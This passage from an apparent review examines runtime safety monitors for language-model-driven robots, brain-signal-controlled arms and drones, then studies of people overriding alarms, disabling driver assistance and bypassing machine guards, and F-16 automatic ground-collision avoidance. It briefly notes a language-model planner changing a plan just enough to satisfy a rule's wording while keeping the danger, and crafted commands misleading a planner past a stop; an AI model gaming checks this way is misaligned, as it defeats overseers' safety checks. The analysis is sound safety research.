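| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

RoboGuard's 39 per cent figure comes from a competitor's test, which measured how it responded to commands. Systems of this kind normally check the finished plan, but the benchmark left out that stage, so the figure is not the share of unsafe plans that a robot with RoboGuard would carry out.

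SafeGate made no errors on 100 unsafe commands, but by the rule of three its true error rate on such commands could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The same team wrote the first hazard templates and built the benchmark, so the templates may suit these commands better than commands written by others. If only one command in 1,000 is unsafe, SafeGate would block or question about 72 safe commands for every unsafe one.

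The benchmark also included ambiguous commands, for which the correct response was to ask for more information. One was to take a bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, with no mention of what the bottle contained. SafeGate asked a question in 28.3 per cent of these cases, compared with 91.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues suggest that SafeGate resolved the other cases by reasoning, but by the benchmark's own standard it was wrong to accept or reject those commands without asking.

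In a further test on 30 hazardous tasks in simulated household scenes, SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard let 28 through. The test included no safe tasks, so a gate that refused everything would have matched SafeGate. The researchers also ran the complete system on a physical robot, but they report only that it worked and give no rates, so we don't know how often a contract correctly stops a robot during a task.

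### Errors in the rule, the perception and the check

When a monitor with written rules makes a wrong decision, the rule may be wrong, the robot may have misperceived the scene, or the check may be too coarse or too late. Developers need to know the cause to choose the right fix, since improving the camera, for example, would not correct a faulty rule.

A food hygiene rule in Huang, Huynh and colleagues' benchmark fits its tasks badly. After touching raw food, the robot must not touch anything clean until it has been sanitised. But the simulator has no way to sanitise the robot, and many tasks begin with raw food already on boards and plates. A robot that follows the demonstrations exactly can therefore break the rule. The researchers attribute these violations to the design of the tasks rather than to the control models. If a working robot enforced the same rule, each of these violations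 would cause an unnecessary stop.

A missing rule is harder to notice. SafeGate's decision rules are fixed, but a language model supplies the list of hazards. If the model misses a hazard and finds nothing else wrong, the decision rules authorise the task by default, and the contract contains no condition for that hazard. The later checks of the plan and the robot's state will not catch the hazard, because they test only the conditions in the contract.

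The monitor in *SAFEMANIP* read exact positions and contacts from the simulator, so perception errors did not affect the results. A real robot has to estimate these from cameras and force sensors. If its camera briefly loses sight of a transparent glass, the monitor may register a release that did not happen. Huang, Huynh and colleagues say that anyone using their rules on hardware must measure how much such errors degrade the monitor's verdicts.

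The check itself can also be too coarse. The benchmark's rule against collisions applies only when an unwanted contact lasts longer than one second, and it ignores force, so it misses a short, hard blow. The test for slipping compares only successive measurements, with a limit of 3 centimetres. It misses a glass sliding through the fingers at 40 centimetres per second, which moves 2 centimetres between measurements. If the glass then falls, the rule about deliberate release may still register a violation, but by then it is too late to tighten the grip.

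### Checking the monitor's verdicts

Huang, Huynh and colleagues tested whether their monitor mostly reported noise by running it on recordings of people steering the robots through the same kinds of task. They measured how often a rule was broken in the runs it applied to. On RoboCasa365, the rate was 0.73 per cent for people and 6.6 per cent for the learned models. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, it was 0.10 per cent for people and 0.8 per cent for the models.

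This makes it unlikely that the monitor raises alarms at random, but it does not show how accurate the monitor is on the models' runs. The recordings contain only successful attempts, while a learned model drops objects, retries and gets stuck in ways a person rarely does. A rule that works well on smooth movements may still misjudge a clumsy recovery.

A reviewer then examined all 81 violations that the monitor had found in the human recordings, along with 19 cases in which it had found none, and agreed with the monitor every time. The reviewer could see the monitor's verdict and a timeline of the conditions behind it, which may have encouraged agreement. Some violations were to be expected, since people bump into cupboards and put things down hard.

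The review is much better evidence about false alarms than about misses. If the monitor had missed a violation in 1 per cent of the cases it passed, a sample of 19 passed cases would still contain no missed violations 83 per cent of the time. Yet the true violation rate in the kitchen recordings would be more than twice the reported rate. The review also excluded the models' own runs, which produced the 6.6 per cent figure.

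The researchers used the same 100 cases to test seven thresholds in the monitor. Changing six of them did not affect any verdict. The seventh limits how long an unwanted contact may last. When they raised it from one second to two, the monitor disagreed with the reviewer in 25 of the 100 cases. The measured collision rate therefore depends on this limit, which the researchers chose so that 90 per cent of measured contacts fell below it.

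### Commands read from brain signals

A person who cannot move their hands may control a robot arm through electrodes on the scalp. A program called a decoder infers from the signals which movement the person is imagining. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) describes GUARDIAN, a monitor for a decoder with four options. Imagining a movement of the left hand means "grasp", the right hand "release", the feet "move", and the tongue "rotate".

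GUARDIAN makes the robot idle if the decoder's probabilities are spread too evenly over the four options, if muscle activity contaminates the signal, or if the decoded intention keeps changing. It also makes the robot idle if the action planned from the signal breaks a written rule, for example because the object is out of reach.

Kim and Parker Jones tested the GUARDIAN monitor with four decoders on 5,184 recorded trials from nine people, without a robot. The decoders were right in 27 to 46 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The monitor halted 52 to 71 per cent of trials. Kim and Parker Jones count a decision as correct when the monitor halts a wrongly decoded command or allows a rightly decoded one, and its decisions were correct in 94 to 97 per cent of trials.

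These figures also give the share of the robot's movements that would be unintended, which matters more to the user. The decoder that was right in 46 per cent of trials was wrong in 540 of every 1,000. The monitor halted 523 commands and made 58 mistakes in all, so it must have let through about 38 wrong commands and halted about 20 right ones. The robot would have carried out the other 477 commands, and about 8 per cent of those movements would have been unintended. For the other three decoders the share is between 8 and 10 per cent. A monitor that is right in 97 per cent of trials can therefore still let the arm do the wrong thing in one of every 12 movements.

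Even a monitor that halts every trial can also score well. In the paper's threshold tests, doing so was correct in 57 to 70 per cent of cases because the decoders were so often wrong. Kim and Parker Jones's definition of a safety violation excludes idling, even when the user is trying to make the arm let go of something.

Even the improvement over that floor is hard to explain. The most common reason for halting was low confidence, but the decoders' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. One decoder was right in 34 per cent of cases when its confidence was about 45 per cent, and in 23 per cent when its confidence was about 85 per cent. Halting on confidence alone gave correct decisions in 71 to 78 per cent of trials. Removing the written rules lowered the full system's score by only two to three percentage points. Others need to repeat the result before anyone relies on it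 with a moving arm.

GUARDIAN reached each decision in less than a millisecond, which is fast enough for any robot arm. How quickly the user can stop the arm depends far more on the decoder, which first needs at least a second of brain signal.

### Takeovers on a surveillance drone

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *SOTER*, measured what happens after a monitor's check. They used SOTER, a programming system for robots, to protect a drone patrolling a city with known, fixed obstacles. The drone's flight controller, route planner and battery management each had a monitor and a verified fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. The flight monitor switched to the fallback when some command could take the drone into an obstacle within two checking intervals.

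On one short course, the drone took 10 seconds with the unprotected controller, which risked collisions, 24 with the fallback alone, and 14 with the monitor switching between the two. The researchers also flew a real drone, but the intervention rates come from about 104 hours and 1,500 kilometres of simulated flight. The primary controllers were in charge for more than 96 per cent of that time. A fallback took control 109 times and, according to Desai and colleagues, averted a potential failure each time. Some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, because the monitor assumes the worst possible command, and the researchers did not rerun the flights without them.

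The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Each time, the monitor had switched to the fallback in time, but the computer did not run it soon enough. If the 109 takeovers do not include these crashes, the protection failed in 34 of 143 emergencies, or 24 per cent, even though the monitor's decision was correct in all 143. The safety proof assumes that the fallback runs at least once in every checking interval, but the ordinary operating system used in the test did not ensure this. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent such crashes, but they did not test one.

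### What the planner can do after a stop

A planner may be right to contest a stop, for example when the monitor has mistaken a reflection for a person, but a faulty planner would contest stops too. Designers have tried four solutions to this problem.

SafeGate does not let the planner contest a stop. After a violation during the task, the monitor halts the robot and blocks every later action. This prevents a planner error, or a cleverly worded command that misleads the planner's language model, from restarting the robot. But a false alarm ends the task, and even a correct stop may leave the robot in a dangerous position. If the robot halts beside a lit hob with a pan in its gripper, for example, the monitor blocks it from turning off the hob. Obi and colleagues describe no condition for releasing the halt. The design suits robots that are safe when they stand still, provided somebody is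 near enough to deal with whatever they were doing.

SOTER returns control to the primary controller automatically. The drone's fallback controller first flies it to an inner region, from which no command can cause a collision within two checking intervals. In the case of the battery, the primary controller resumes once the charge is above 85 per cent. The planner cannot shorten the takeover, but a single alarm does not end the mission. Desai and colleagues let the programmer choose the size of the inner region, which involves a tradeoff between frequent switching and longer takeovers.

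Automatically returning control to the planner relies on the danger being temporary. If a fault in the planner keeps steering the drone towards the same wall, the monitor has to take over again after each return. The proof covers every takeover, but the simulated drone's fallback did not always run in time. With a 24 per cent chance of failure per takeover, three independent takeovers would carry a 56 per cent chance of at least one crash. A limit on the number of returns, followed by a latched stop, would contain such a fault.

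A monitor can request a different plan only before the robot moves or when the robot can safely wait. SafeGate requests one when a plan violates the contract. It identifies the step, the action and the condition that failed, allows a fixed number of repairs, and rejects the task if none succeeds. Many violations need only a small correction, such as opening a cupboard fully before reaching into it, so rejecting the task at the first violation would discard a workable plan.

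Each repair, however, gives the planner another chance to get an unsafe plan past the check. If the check misses 5 per cent of unsafe plans and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of four unsafe plans passes is 18.5 per cent. A language model that receives an exact description of the failed condition may also change the plan just enough to satisfy the rule's wording without removing the danger. More accurate checking would not prevent this, because the rule itself is incomplete.

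When a robot has several monitors, their commands may conflict. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a version of SOTER for a widely used robot software platform, resolves these conflicts with a fixed order of priority. In its demonstration, two small wheeled robots share a floor, each with monitors for collisions, for leaving the permitted area and for low battery, in that order of priority. If the collision monitor tells the robot to wait while the battery monitor tells it to go to the charger, the robot waits. Voting would not help here, because each monitor checks a different condition.

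A fixed priority makes the outcome predictable, and engineers can examine the order before the robot is used, but the order is right only for the situations they had in mind. For example, a wheeled robot that waits for its neighbour until its battery runs out only blocks the aisle, whereas a drone with the same priorities falls. The ranking is clearer in aircraft designs that put avoiding the ground ahead of staying within airspace limits, since hitting the ground is nearly always worse than leaving the permitted airspace.

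SOTER's safety proof for combining monitors requires each protected part of the robot to control different outputs, so it does not cover the fallbacks for collision, boundary and battery, which all have to drive the same wheels. Desai and colleagues describe coordinated switching between monitors as future work, and in *SOTER on ROS* programmers still combine the monitors by hand. The demonstration showed in simulation that a priority scheme can run, but it did not establish how often the scheme chooses well because it reported no rates of conflict or collision.

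When SafeGate's language model finds a hazard that no template covers, the system refuses to continue until the user adds a template. This keeps the robot from proceeding without a rule, but the person who wants the task done then writes the condition that decides whether the robot may do it. A template that is too lenient would also remove protection from later tasks, without an explicit override.

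## Experiments and surveys on people overriding safety systems

People who can overrule a monitor adjust to its mistakes. They may take a stop less seriously after the robot has stopped several times for a reflection, or watch the robot instead of getting on with other work after it has failed to stop. Psychologists distinguish between compliance with an alarm system and reliance on it. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert.

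In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and missed alarms should reduce only reliance, the tendency to assume there is no hazard when the monitor is silent. For example, if a monitor often raises false alarms but never misses a hazard, people have reason to doubt its alarms but can safely rely on it when it is silent.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

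Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this theory on 32 students who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target, and pressed a key whenever a gauge left its permitted range. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic. After practising, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm prone to false alarms, and one had an alarm prone to misses. The last two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

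| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the 40 trials with a failure | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Alarms in the 40 trials without a failure | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' ability to tell failures from normal trials (*d′*, where guessing gives 0) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
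| Average time to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Both imperfect alarms were right in 48 of the 80 trials, but the false alarms harmed performance more. Students who had them detected failures less well than students with no alarm. They agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms and 35 per cent of the false ones. After a true alarm, they took about four times as long to respond as the group with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first.

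The false alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. Since this alarm never missed a failure, the students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But in those trials they kept the ball on target less well than the group with the perfect alarm. The reported test statistic implies a very large difference, about 1.9 standard deviations. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms damage their trust in the whole system.

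The alarm's misses affected students as the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded quickly to its few alarms and never rejected one. When the alarm was silent, they watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed, but they also reported a failure in 18 per cent of the normal trials.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had already seen signs of this pattern in an eye-tracking experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Frequent false alarms drew people's eyes towards the monitored gauges and away from their other tasks, though the experiment had too little statistical power to be conclusive.

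Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are worse than misses overall. Their evidence is good for the gauge but weaker for the joystick task, where the difference between the two groups with imperfect alarms could be due to chance. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers excluded one student. The group with false alarms also heard 72 alarms, while the miss-prone group heard 8, so the sound itself may have distracted the false-alarm group.

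The gauge failed about once a minute, far more often than people step in front of a warehouse robot. Warehouse staff may see only false stops for weeks, and an experiment lasting less than an hour cannot show how that affects compliance.

### When a supervisor decides to step in

Someone supervising several robots may have to judge from their movements alone whether one needs help. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, studied this with twelve people and a team of simulated vehicles that drove back and forth among ten obstacles. In 80 per cent of encounters, a vehicle detected the obstacle and steered around it. In the rest, the supervisor had to remove the obstacle to prevent a crash.

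The screen did not show whether a vehicle had detected an obstacle. The supervisor lost half as many points for removing one as for a crash, so intervening saved points on average only when a crash was more likely than not.

The vehicles drove freely until they reached the edge of their safe set and then turned away as hard as they could. Until that moment, a vehicle that had detected the obstacle looked just like one that had not. In an earlier phase, the researchers recorded where people stepped in, and in 397 of 440 cases the vehicle could still have avoided the obstacle by itself.

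When the vehicles used the exact safe set, supervisors made an average of 12.54 needless interventions per trial. The average fell to 7.31 when the vehicles turned earlier, at a boundary estimated from where each supervisor had stepped in, and to 4.68 when they treated every obstacle as twice its real size. The difference between the last two averages could be due to chance, so a generous fixed margin did at least as well as a model of each supervisor.

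These results show that a monitor that waits until the last safe moment makes the fewest false interventions itself but can lead the person watching to make the most. The mathematical proofs leave out this effect. Turning earlier lets the person see that the vehicle is avoiding an obstacle, but it makes detours longer. A display of the obstacles each vehicle had detected might achieve the same without the longer detours, but the study did not test one. The study also did not show conclusively that fewer needless interventions led to more trust or better team performance. The analysis covers only eleven people, all under 30, and only points were at stake.

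### Sharing the controls with a safety filter

Drivers can feel overruled even when a monitor is right, and how it takes control affects that feeling. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two monitors with 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Both monitors used the same neural network to estimate the car's remaining safety margin before it could no longer avoid leaving the track or hitting an opponent. They differed only in how they intervened.

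The "last-resort" monitor did nothing until the margin reached zero, then replaced the driver's steering and pedal commands with those of a fallback. The "human-centred" filter limited how fast the margin could shrink, as a barrier function does, by requiring each command to preserve at least 70 per cent of the current margin over the next time step. If the driver's command failed this test, the filter tried 2,000 mixtures of the driver's and the fallback's commands and applied the acceptable one closest to the driver's. Simple blending does not check a mixture before using it.

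Each participant drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with the assigned monitor, and another five without help, except for a control group that had no monitor in any session. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, so that expecting help would affect all groups alike.

| | Human-centred filter | Last-resort monitor | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
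| Participants | 29 | 29 | 25 |
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% | – |
| Average change to the driver's commands | 0.184 | 0.305 | – |
| Accidents per minute, compared with the filter | – | No significant difference | Significantly more |
| Drivers' sense of control, compared with the filter | – | Significantly lower | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction, compared with the filter | – | Significantly lower | Significantly lower |

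Drivers had almost no accidents with the filter. The improvement over unassisted driving came from leaving the track less often, since the difference in collisions was not significant. Oh and colleagues could not train the filter to assume the worst possible behavior from opponents, because it would then have made overtaking impossible.

The filter intervened 50% more often than the last-resort monitor, yet drivers using the filter felt more in control. The number of interventions is therefore a poor guide to how overruled people feel. Many small corrections that follow the driver's intention seem to bother people less than a few abrupt takeovers.

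Oh and colleagues also conclude that the filter does not reduce the driver's sense of control compared with having no monitor, but their data don't establish this. The unassisted group had the highest average score, and the groups were too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of control.

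Performance did not differ significantly either. The group with the filter had the fastest average lap in the middle session, at just under three minutes. When the researchers took the monitors away, both assisted groups slowed down and were slightly slower than the group that had never had help. This may be due to over-reliance or to chance.

The study did not measure whether drivers would have switched either monitor off, or how many interventions were false. The simulator gave no sensation of movement and a crash could not hurt anyone, so drivers may have taken more risks and minded a sudden takeover less than they would on a real track.

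### Whether an override makes a monitor more accurate

A person who can override a safety monitor will cancel some correct interventions as well as false ones. Designers often justify the override by arguing that the person will correct the monitor's mistakes. In an invented example, a monitor intervenes 100 times, and 90 of the interventions are right and 10 are false. If a person cancels 70 per cent of the false interventions and 5 per cent of the right ones, the override removes 7 false interventions but lets 4.5 hazards through.

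The override raises the number of correct outcomes from 90 to 92.5 out of 100, counting the 85.5 right interventions that remain and the 7 false ones that the person cancels. But the person also cancels 4.5 right interventions, so the override is worthwhile only if 4.5 hazards do less harm than 7 false stops, meaning that a hazard is less than about 1.6 times as harmful as a false stop. If a false stop delays a robot for ten seconds and a hazard can break someone's leg, the override does more harm than good.

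The result depends heavily on how often the monitor was right. The table keeps the person's judgement the same and changes only the monitor's accuracy.

| Right interventions per 100 | False stops removed | Hazards readmitted | The override helps if a hazard costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63.7 | 0.45 | 142 false stops |
| 50 | 35 | 2.5 | 14 false stops |
| 90 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.6 false stops |
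| 99 | 0.7 | 4.95 | 0.14 false stops |

The first row matches the warehouse monitor from the probability calculations, whose alarms were true only 9 per cent of the time. Overriding that monitor can be sensible, but it is harmful if a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop. As a monitor improves, the case for letting people cancel its interventions weakens. When 90 of every 100 interventions are right and a hazard is as bad as 100 false stops, overrides do net harm if the person cancels more than about one right intervention in 1,300.

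The invented rates are close to those in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, where students rejected 65 per cent of the false alarms and 7 per cent of the true ones. They heard 32 false and 40 true alarms, so they rejected about 21 false alarms and missed about three failures. Those rejections break even if a missed failure is 7.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the students had judged equally well with an alarm that was right 90 per cent of the time, the break-even ratio would have dropped to about 1. People adapt to better alarms, but not completely. Even the students with the perfect alarm wrongly disagreed with 4 per cent of its alarms.

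Reaction time limits what an override can achieve. The warehouse robot in the first section stops 1.2 seconds after a person appears, including the delay before its brakes act. The students who had frequent false alarms took 1.69 seconds to judge an alarm. Someone that slow could shorten a false stop but not prevent it. If the robot waited for that person's decision before braking, it would travel another 2.5 metres, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. Workers who aren't expecting an alarm would probably take longer to decide. The robot should therefore brake first, then give the person time to look around and decide whether to release it.

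Looking around helps only if it gives the person information the monitor lacks. A worker beside the robot can see that the obstacle is a strip of plastic, and may correctly cancel nearly all such stops. A remote operator who sees only the word "obstacle" on a screen has to guess. For the monitor with 90 right interventions per 100, an operator who cancels 20 per cent at random cancels 18 right ones and only 2 false ones. Overriding then helps only if a missed hazard does less than a ninth as much harm as a false stop.

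The calculation treats every hazard that an override lets back in as equally harmful. After cancelling the intervention, the person may steer around the danger, which reduces the harm, or leave the monitor switched off, which increases it. The experiments described here do not show how often either happens.

### Drivers who switch assistance off

Cars offer the most survey evidence on why people disable automatic interventions. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed about 1,500 car owners in January 2025 and found that 54 per cent switched off at least one of five assistance features at least some of the time. The figure was 34 per cent for automatic emergency braking, 42 per cent for lane-keeping assistance and 46 per cent for speed assistance.

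Drivers gave different reasons for switching off different features. Half of those who switched off lane-keeping assistance found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. One owner described her steering wheel suddenly turning as she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars. Most of those who switched off speed assistance said they did not need it.

Some of this annoyance is deliberate. In Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?*, an engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for insurers, explains that his organisation looks for the safest car rather than the one with the fewest false interventions, and that these goals often conflict. A car that intervenes sooner is more insurable but more irritating. If drivers respond by switching the feature off, the extra caution protects nobody. Passingham also points out that in many cars, turning off routine lane-keeping disables the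 emergency version too, so drivers who switch off an annoying function can lose a valuable one.

Other surveys give different figures. The road safety charity Brake found that 35 per cent of drivers in its British survey had switched off at least one safety feature. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* reports that one in five Australian drivers of equipped cars had done so, and CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* reports that 16 per cent had turned off automatic emergency braking. Differences in question wording and in the cars people drive may explain much of the variation.

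For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) avoided relying on drivers' memories by recording the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, for servicing. They looked at systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car. Carrier Management (2024) reports that front crash prevention (a collision warning or automatic braking) was on in 94 per cent of the cars.

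This is consistent with the British survey. If 34 per cent of drivers switched emergency braking off on one trip in six, it would be off in only about 6 per cent of cars at any moment. A survey of whether people ever disable a feature can therefore greatly overstate how often it is off. The dealership check shows how many systems are off, but not why, or whether the driver had switched one off just before it was needed. It also leaves out cars serviced elsewhere.

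The same study suggests that drivers are less likely to turn off better-designed systems. Lane departure systems were on in 87 per cent of the cars, up from 51 per cent in a similar study eight years earlier, according to *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* by IIHS, an American road safety institute. IIHS says many drivers found the alerts in early systems annoying and that carmakers have largely solved this problem. But drivers may also have grown used to the systems, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

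### Bypassed safeguards on machines

Factory workers can override a safeguard by taping down a switch or removing a guard. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that Germany's statutory accident insurance carried out between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them workplace safety professionals, estimated that 27.2 per cent of the machines in their companies had bypassed safeguards, 17.2 per cent temporarily for particular tasks and 10 per cent permanently. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because it exposes people who don't know about it.

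The survey covers machines in general rather than robots, and most of the safeguards it asks about are physical. The closest equivalent to a robot's laser scanner is a light barrier, which stops a machine when something interrupts its beam. About 15 per cent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed light barriers and similar devices, compared with 45 per cent for movable guards and 32 per cent for fixed ones. According to DGUV, the first figure is lower because people generally find these devices less of a hindrance than guards.

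Workers most often bypassed safeguards to find and clear faults, a task named by 63 per cent of respondents, followed by setting up machines and repairing them. In these cases, the safeguard may be correctly detecting a person near moving parts, but the person has to see those parts move to do the job. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body concerned with safety standards, attributes much bypassing to machines that offer no safe way of doing such work. A mode that lets the machine move slowly while a technician watches might remove this motive, but more accurate detection would not.

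Half of the respondents said a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard, and only 17 per cent could rule it out. In companies where superiors tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that it affected 33 per cent of machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. DGUV takes this as evidence that managers influence bypassing, but the causation could also run the other way, since managers are more likely to encounter bypassing where it is common.

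All these figures are estimates by people who chose to answer a questionnaire, which DGUV distributed through trade fairs, seminars and social media. Safety professionals may notice more bypassing than others do, or workers may hide it from them. The figures also do not show whether bypassing has declined. KANBrief cites a 2006 study that put the share of bypassed protective devices at about 37 per cent, but that study counted devices, while the newer survey counted machines.

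A quarter of the respondents said that bypassing had already caused an accident in a company they worked for or supervised. These answers cannot give an accident rate without the number of machines and working hours behind them. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) gives an expert estimate that bypassing causes slightly more than a quarter of all accidents at machines. If that estimate and the 27.2 per cent figure were both right, and the machines were otherwise equally dangerous, a machine with a bypassed safeguard would have about 2.2 times as many accidents as one without. According to the same publication, most people who work at such machines know about the bypass, but few feel at greater risk.

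## Flight tests and service record of automatic ground-collision avoidance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell into a steepening dive. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor, flying nearby, called "two recover" over the radio three times. Auto GCAS took over during the third call. A press account reposted in *Auto-GCAS at work* gives the aircraft's altitude at that point as 8,760 feet (2,670 metres) and its speed as 652 knots. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

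There is unusually good evidence that this automatic intervention was needed. The student woke up during the recovery and pulled on the stick, but he was in no state to have started the recovery himself. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes him as saying he thought he was waking up in bed. Even so, Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that the instructor could not tell at first whether the system or the student had recovered the aircraft.

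### From a predicted path to a pull-up

Like the robot monitors that simulate braking before they pass a command, Auto GCAS constantly simulates its own escape. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights, as Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), explained to Air & Space Forces Magazine. During the flight, the computer repeats four steps:

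1. Find the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation.
2. Scan the map around the aircraft's path and reduce it to a profile of the highest points.
3. Simulate the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now.
4. Compare that path with the profile plus a safety buffer, and start the recovery as soon as the two touch.

The simulation has to match the real aircraft closely. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a reporter's account of flying in the back seat during the 1998 tests, describes a model that tracked fuel use, the weight and drag of weapons, and the computer's delays.

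The recovery is always the same roll and pull-up, at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and lasts until the aircraft's path clears the terrain. The 1998 version rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees per second and started the roll more sharply than any pilot could command. When the test pilot triggered one recovery by hand, a spare data cartridge broke loose, hit the canopy and flew towards the reporter.

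A single manoeuvre is easy to verify, and pilots know it from their training. But a system with only one manoeuvre sometimes intervenes earlier than necessary. If a pilot flies towards a mountain intending to turn away, the system acts when a straight pull-up is about to become impossible, even if a turn would still work a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues mention experimental designs for small drones and cargo aircraft that choose among three or more manoeuvres.

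The 1998 team tested more than 350 manoeuvres in 29 flights and avoided the risk of a crash by setting the minimum altitude artificially high. In a simulated blackout, they set it at 6,000 feet. The system took over at about 12,200 feet, when the aircraft was pointing 55 degrees below the horizon and losing about 900 feet per second. The aircraft levelled out 280 feet above the minimum. This kind of test can check whether the aircraft follows the simulated path, but it cannot reveal an error in the terrain map.

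### Why preventing collisions came third

The developers ranked preventing collisions below "do no harm" and "do not interfere", which makes sense because an alert pilot would avoid the ground without the system on almost every flight. If the system caused harm even occasionally, it could easily destroy more aircraft than it saved.

According to Burns, before automatic collision avoidance, engineers had fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems, yet the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings were useless to a pilot who had passed out, and they often came so early that alert pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. The designers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, therefore ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

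The ranking matters most when a recovery might not help. Auto GCAS stays inactive during refuelling and after subsystem failures. It also must not start a recovery during landing, at very low speed, or when the nose points too far above the direction of flight. The developers accepted that the system would miss some interventions in these cases, because a recovery might itself cause a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses two fatal accidents to show the need for the system, and one of them happened on a landing approach, when the landing restriction might have kept Auto GCAS inactive. A warehouse robot's designers can usually put preventing collisions first, because the robot's fallback is to stand still.

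"Do no harm" also requires the system to check its own inputs. If the inertial navigation system failed and gave a false attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two simple checks against such failures. One looks for the regular "heartbeat" signal that each working component sends, and the other rejects values outside a reasonable range. Auto GCAS has hardware and software tests intended to stop any single failure from causing a dangerous recovery.

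The 1998 version also compared the ground height measured by its radar altimeter with the stored map. When the aircraft flew upside down, the altimeter lost its reading and the system relied on inertial navigation instead. If the system had required an altimeter reading at all times, it would not have protected an inverted pilot, who may need it most. Each additional check makes a harmful recovery less likely, but it can also keep the system from acting in an emergency.

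### The 1.5-second criterion

Pilots often dive at the ground on purpose, for instance to attack a target, so a dive alone does not justify an automatic recovery. The 1995 study of when pilots pull up without automatic help covered dives at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads. After each run, the pilots rated the timing, their anxiety, and the precision and aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the anxiety rating helped identify runs in which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

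The researchers measured when a recovery started by the "time available", the number of seconds the pilot could still have waited and just cleared the ground. Pilots did not want the time available to fall below about 1.5 seconds, so the designers count an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it starts with less time than that remaining.

Time available is different from time to impact, although both Burns and the 1998 account describe the 1.5 seconds as the time before hitting the ground. At 652 knots in a 55-degree dive, roughly the student's situation, an aircraft descends about 900 feet per second. A steady 5 g pull-up at that speed would take about 3,800 feet of altitude, so an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact, at about 1,350 feet, would be too low to recover.

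Earlier designers had defined nuisances by height above the ground, but a height threshold that suits a shallow dive would be far too low for a steep one. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft descends about 1,350 feet in the student's dive and only about 200 feet in a 10-degree dive at 450 knots. Lyons and colleagues argue that the time criterion can be the same for all aircraft, because the calculation of the last possible recovery already accounts for how well each one manoeuvres.

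Burns says that the designers set Auto GCAS to act with only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, well inside the 1.5-second limit. This margin allows for some differences between pilots, which the 1998 account suggests can be large. As the aircraft flew towards a mountain, the reporter wanted to pull up about two seconds before the test pilot would have. A pilot prepared to wait until half a second remained could still find an automatic recovery at 0.8 seconds premature.

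The criterion covers recoveries that begin too early in a real dive. It does not measure how often a wrong map or a faulty sensor might cause a recovery when the aircraft is in no danger. In the 1998 demonstration, a low-level run at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots produced no nuisance recoveries, which is encouraging, but the run was only part of a one-hour flight. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports that engineers later adjusted the path predictions and altitude buffers, partly to reduce nuisance recoveries.

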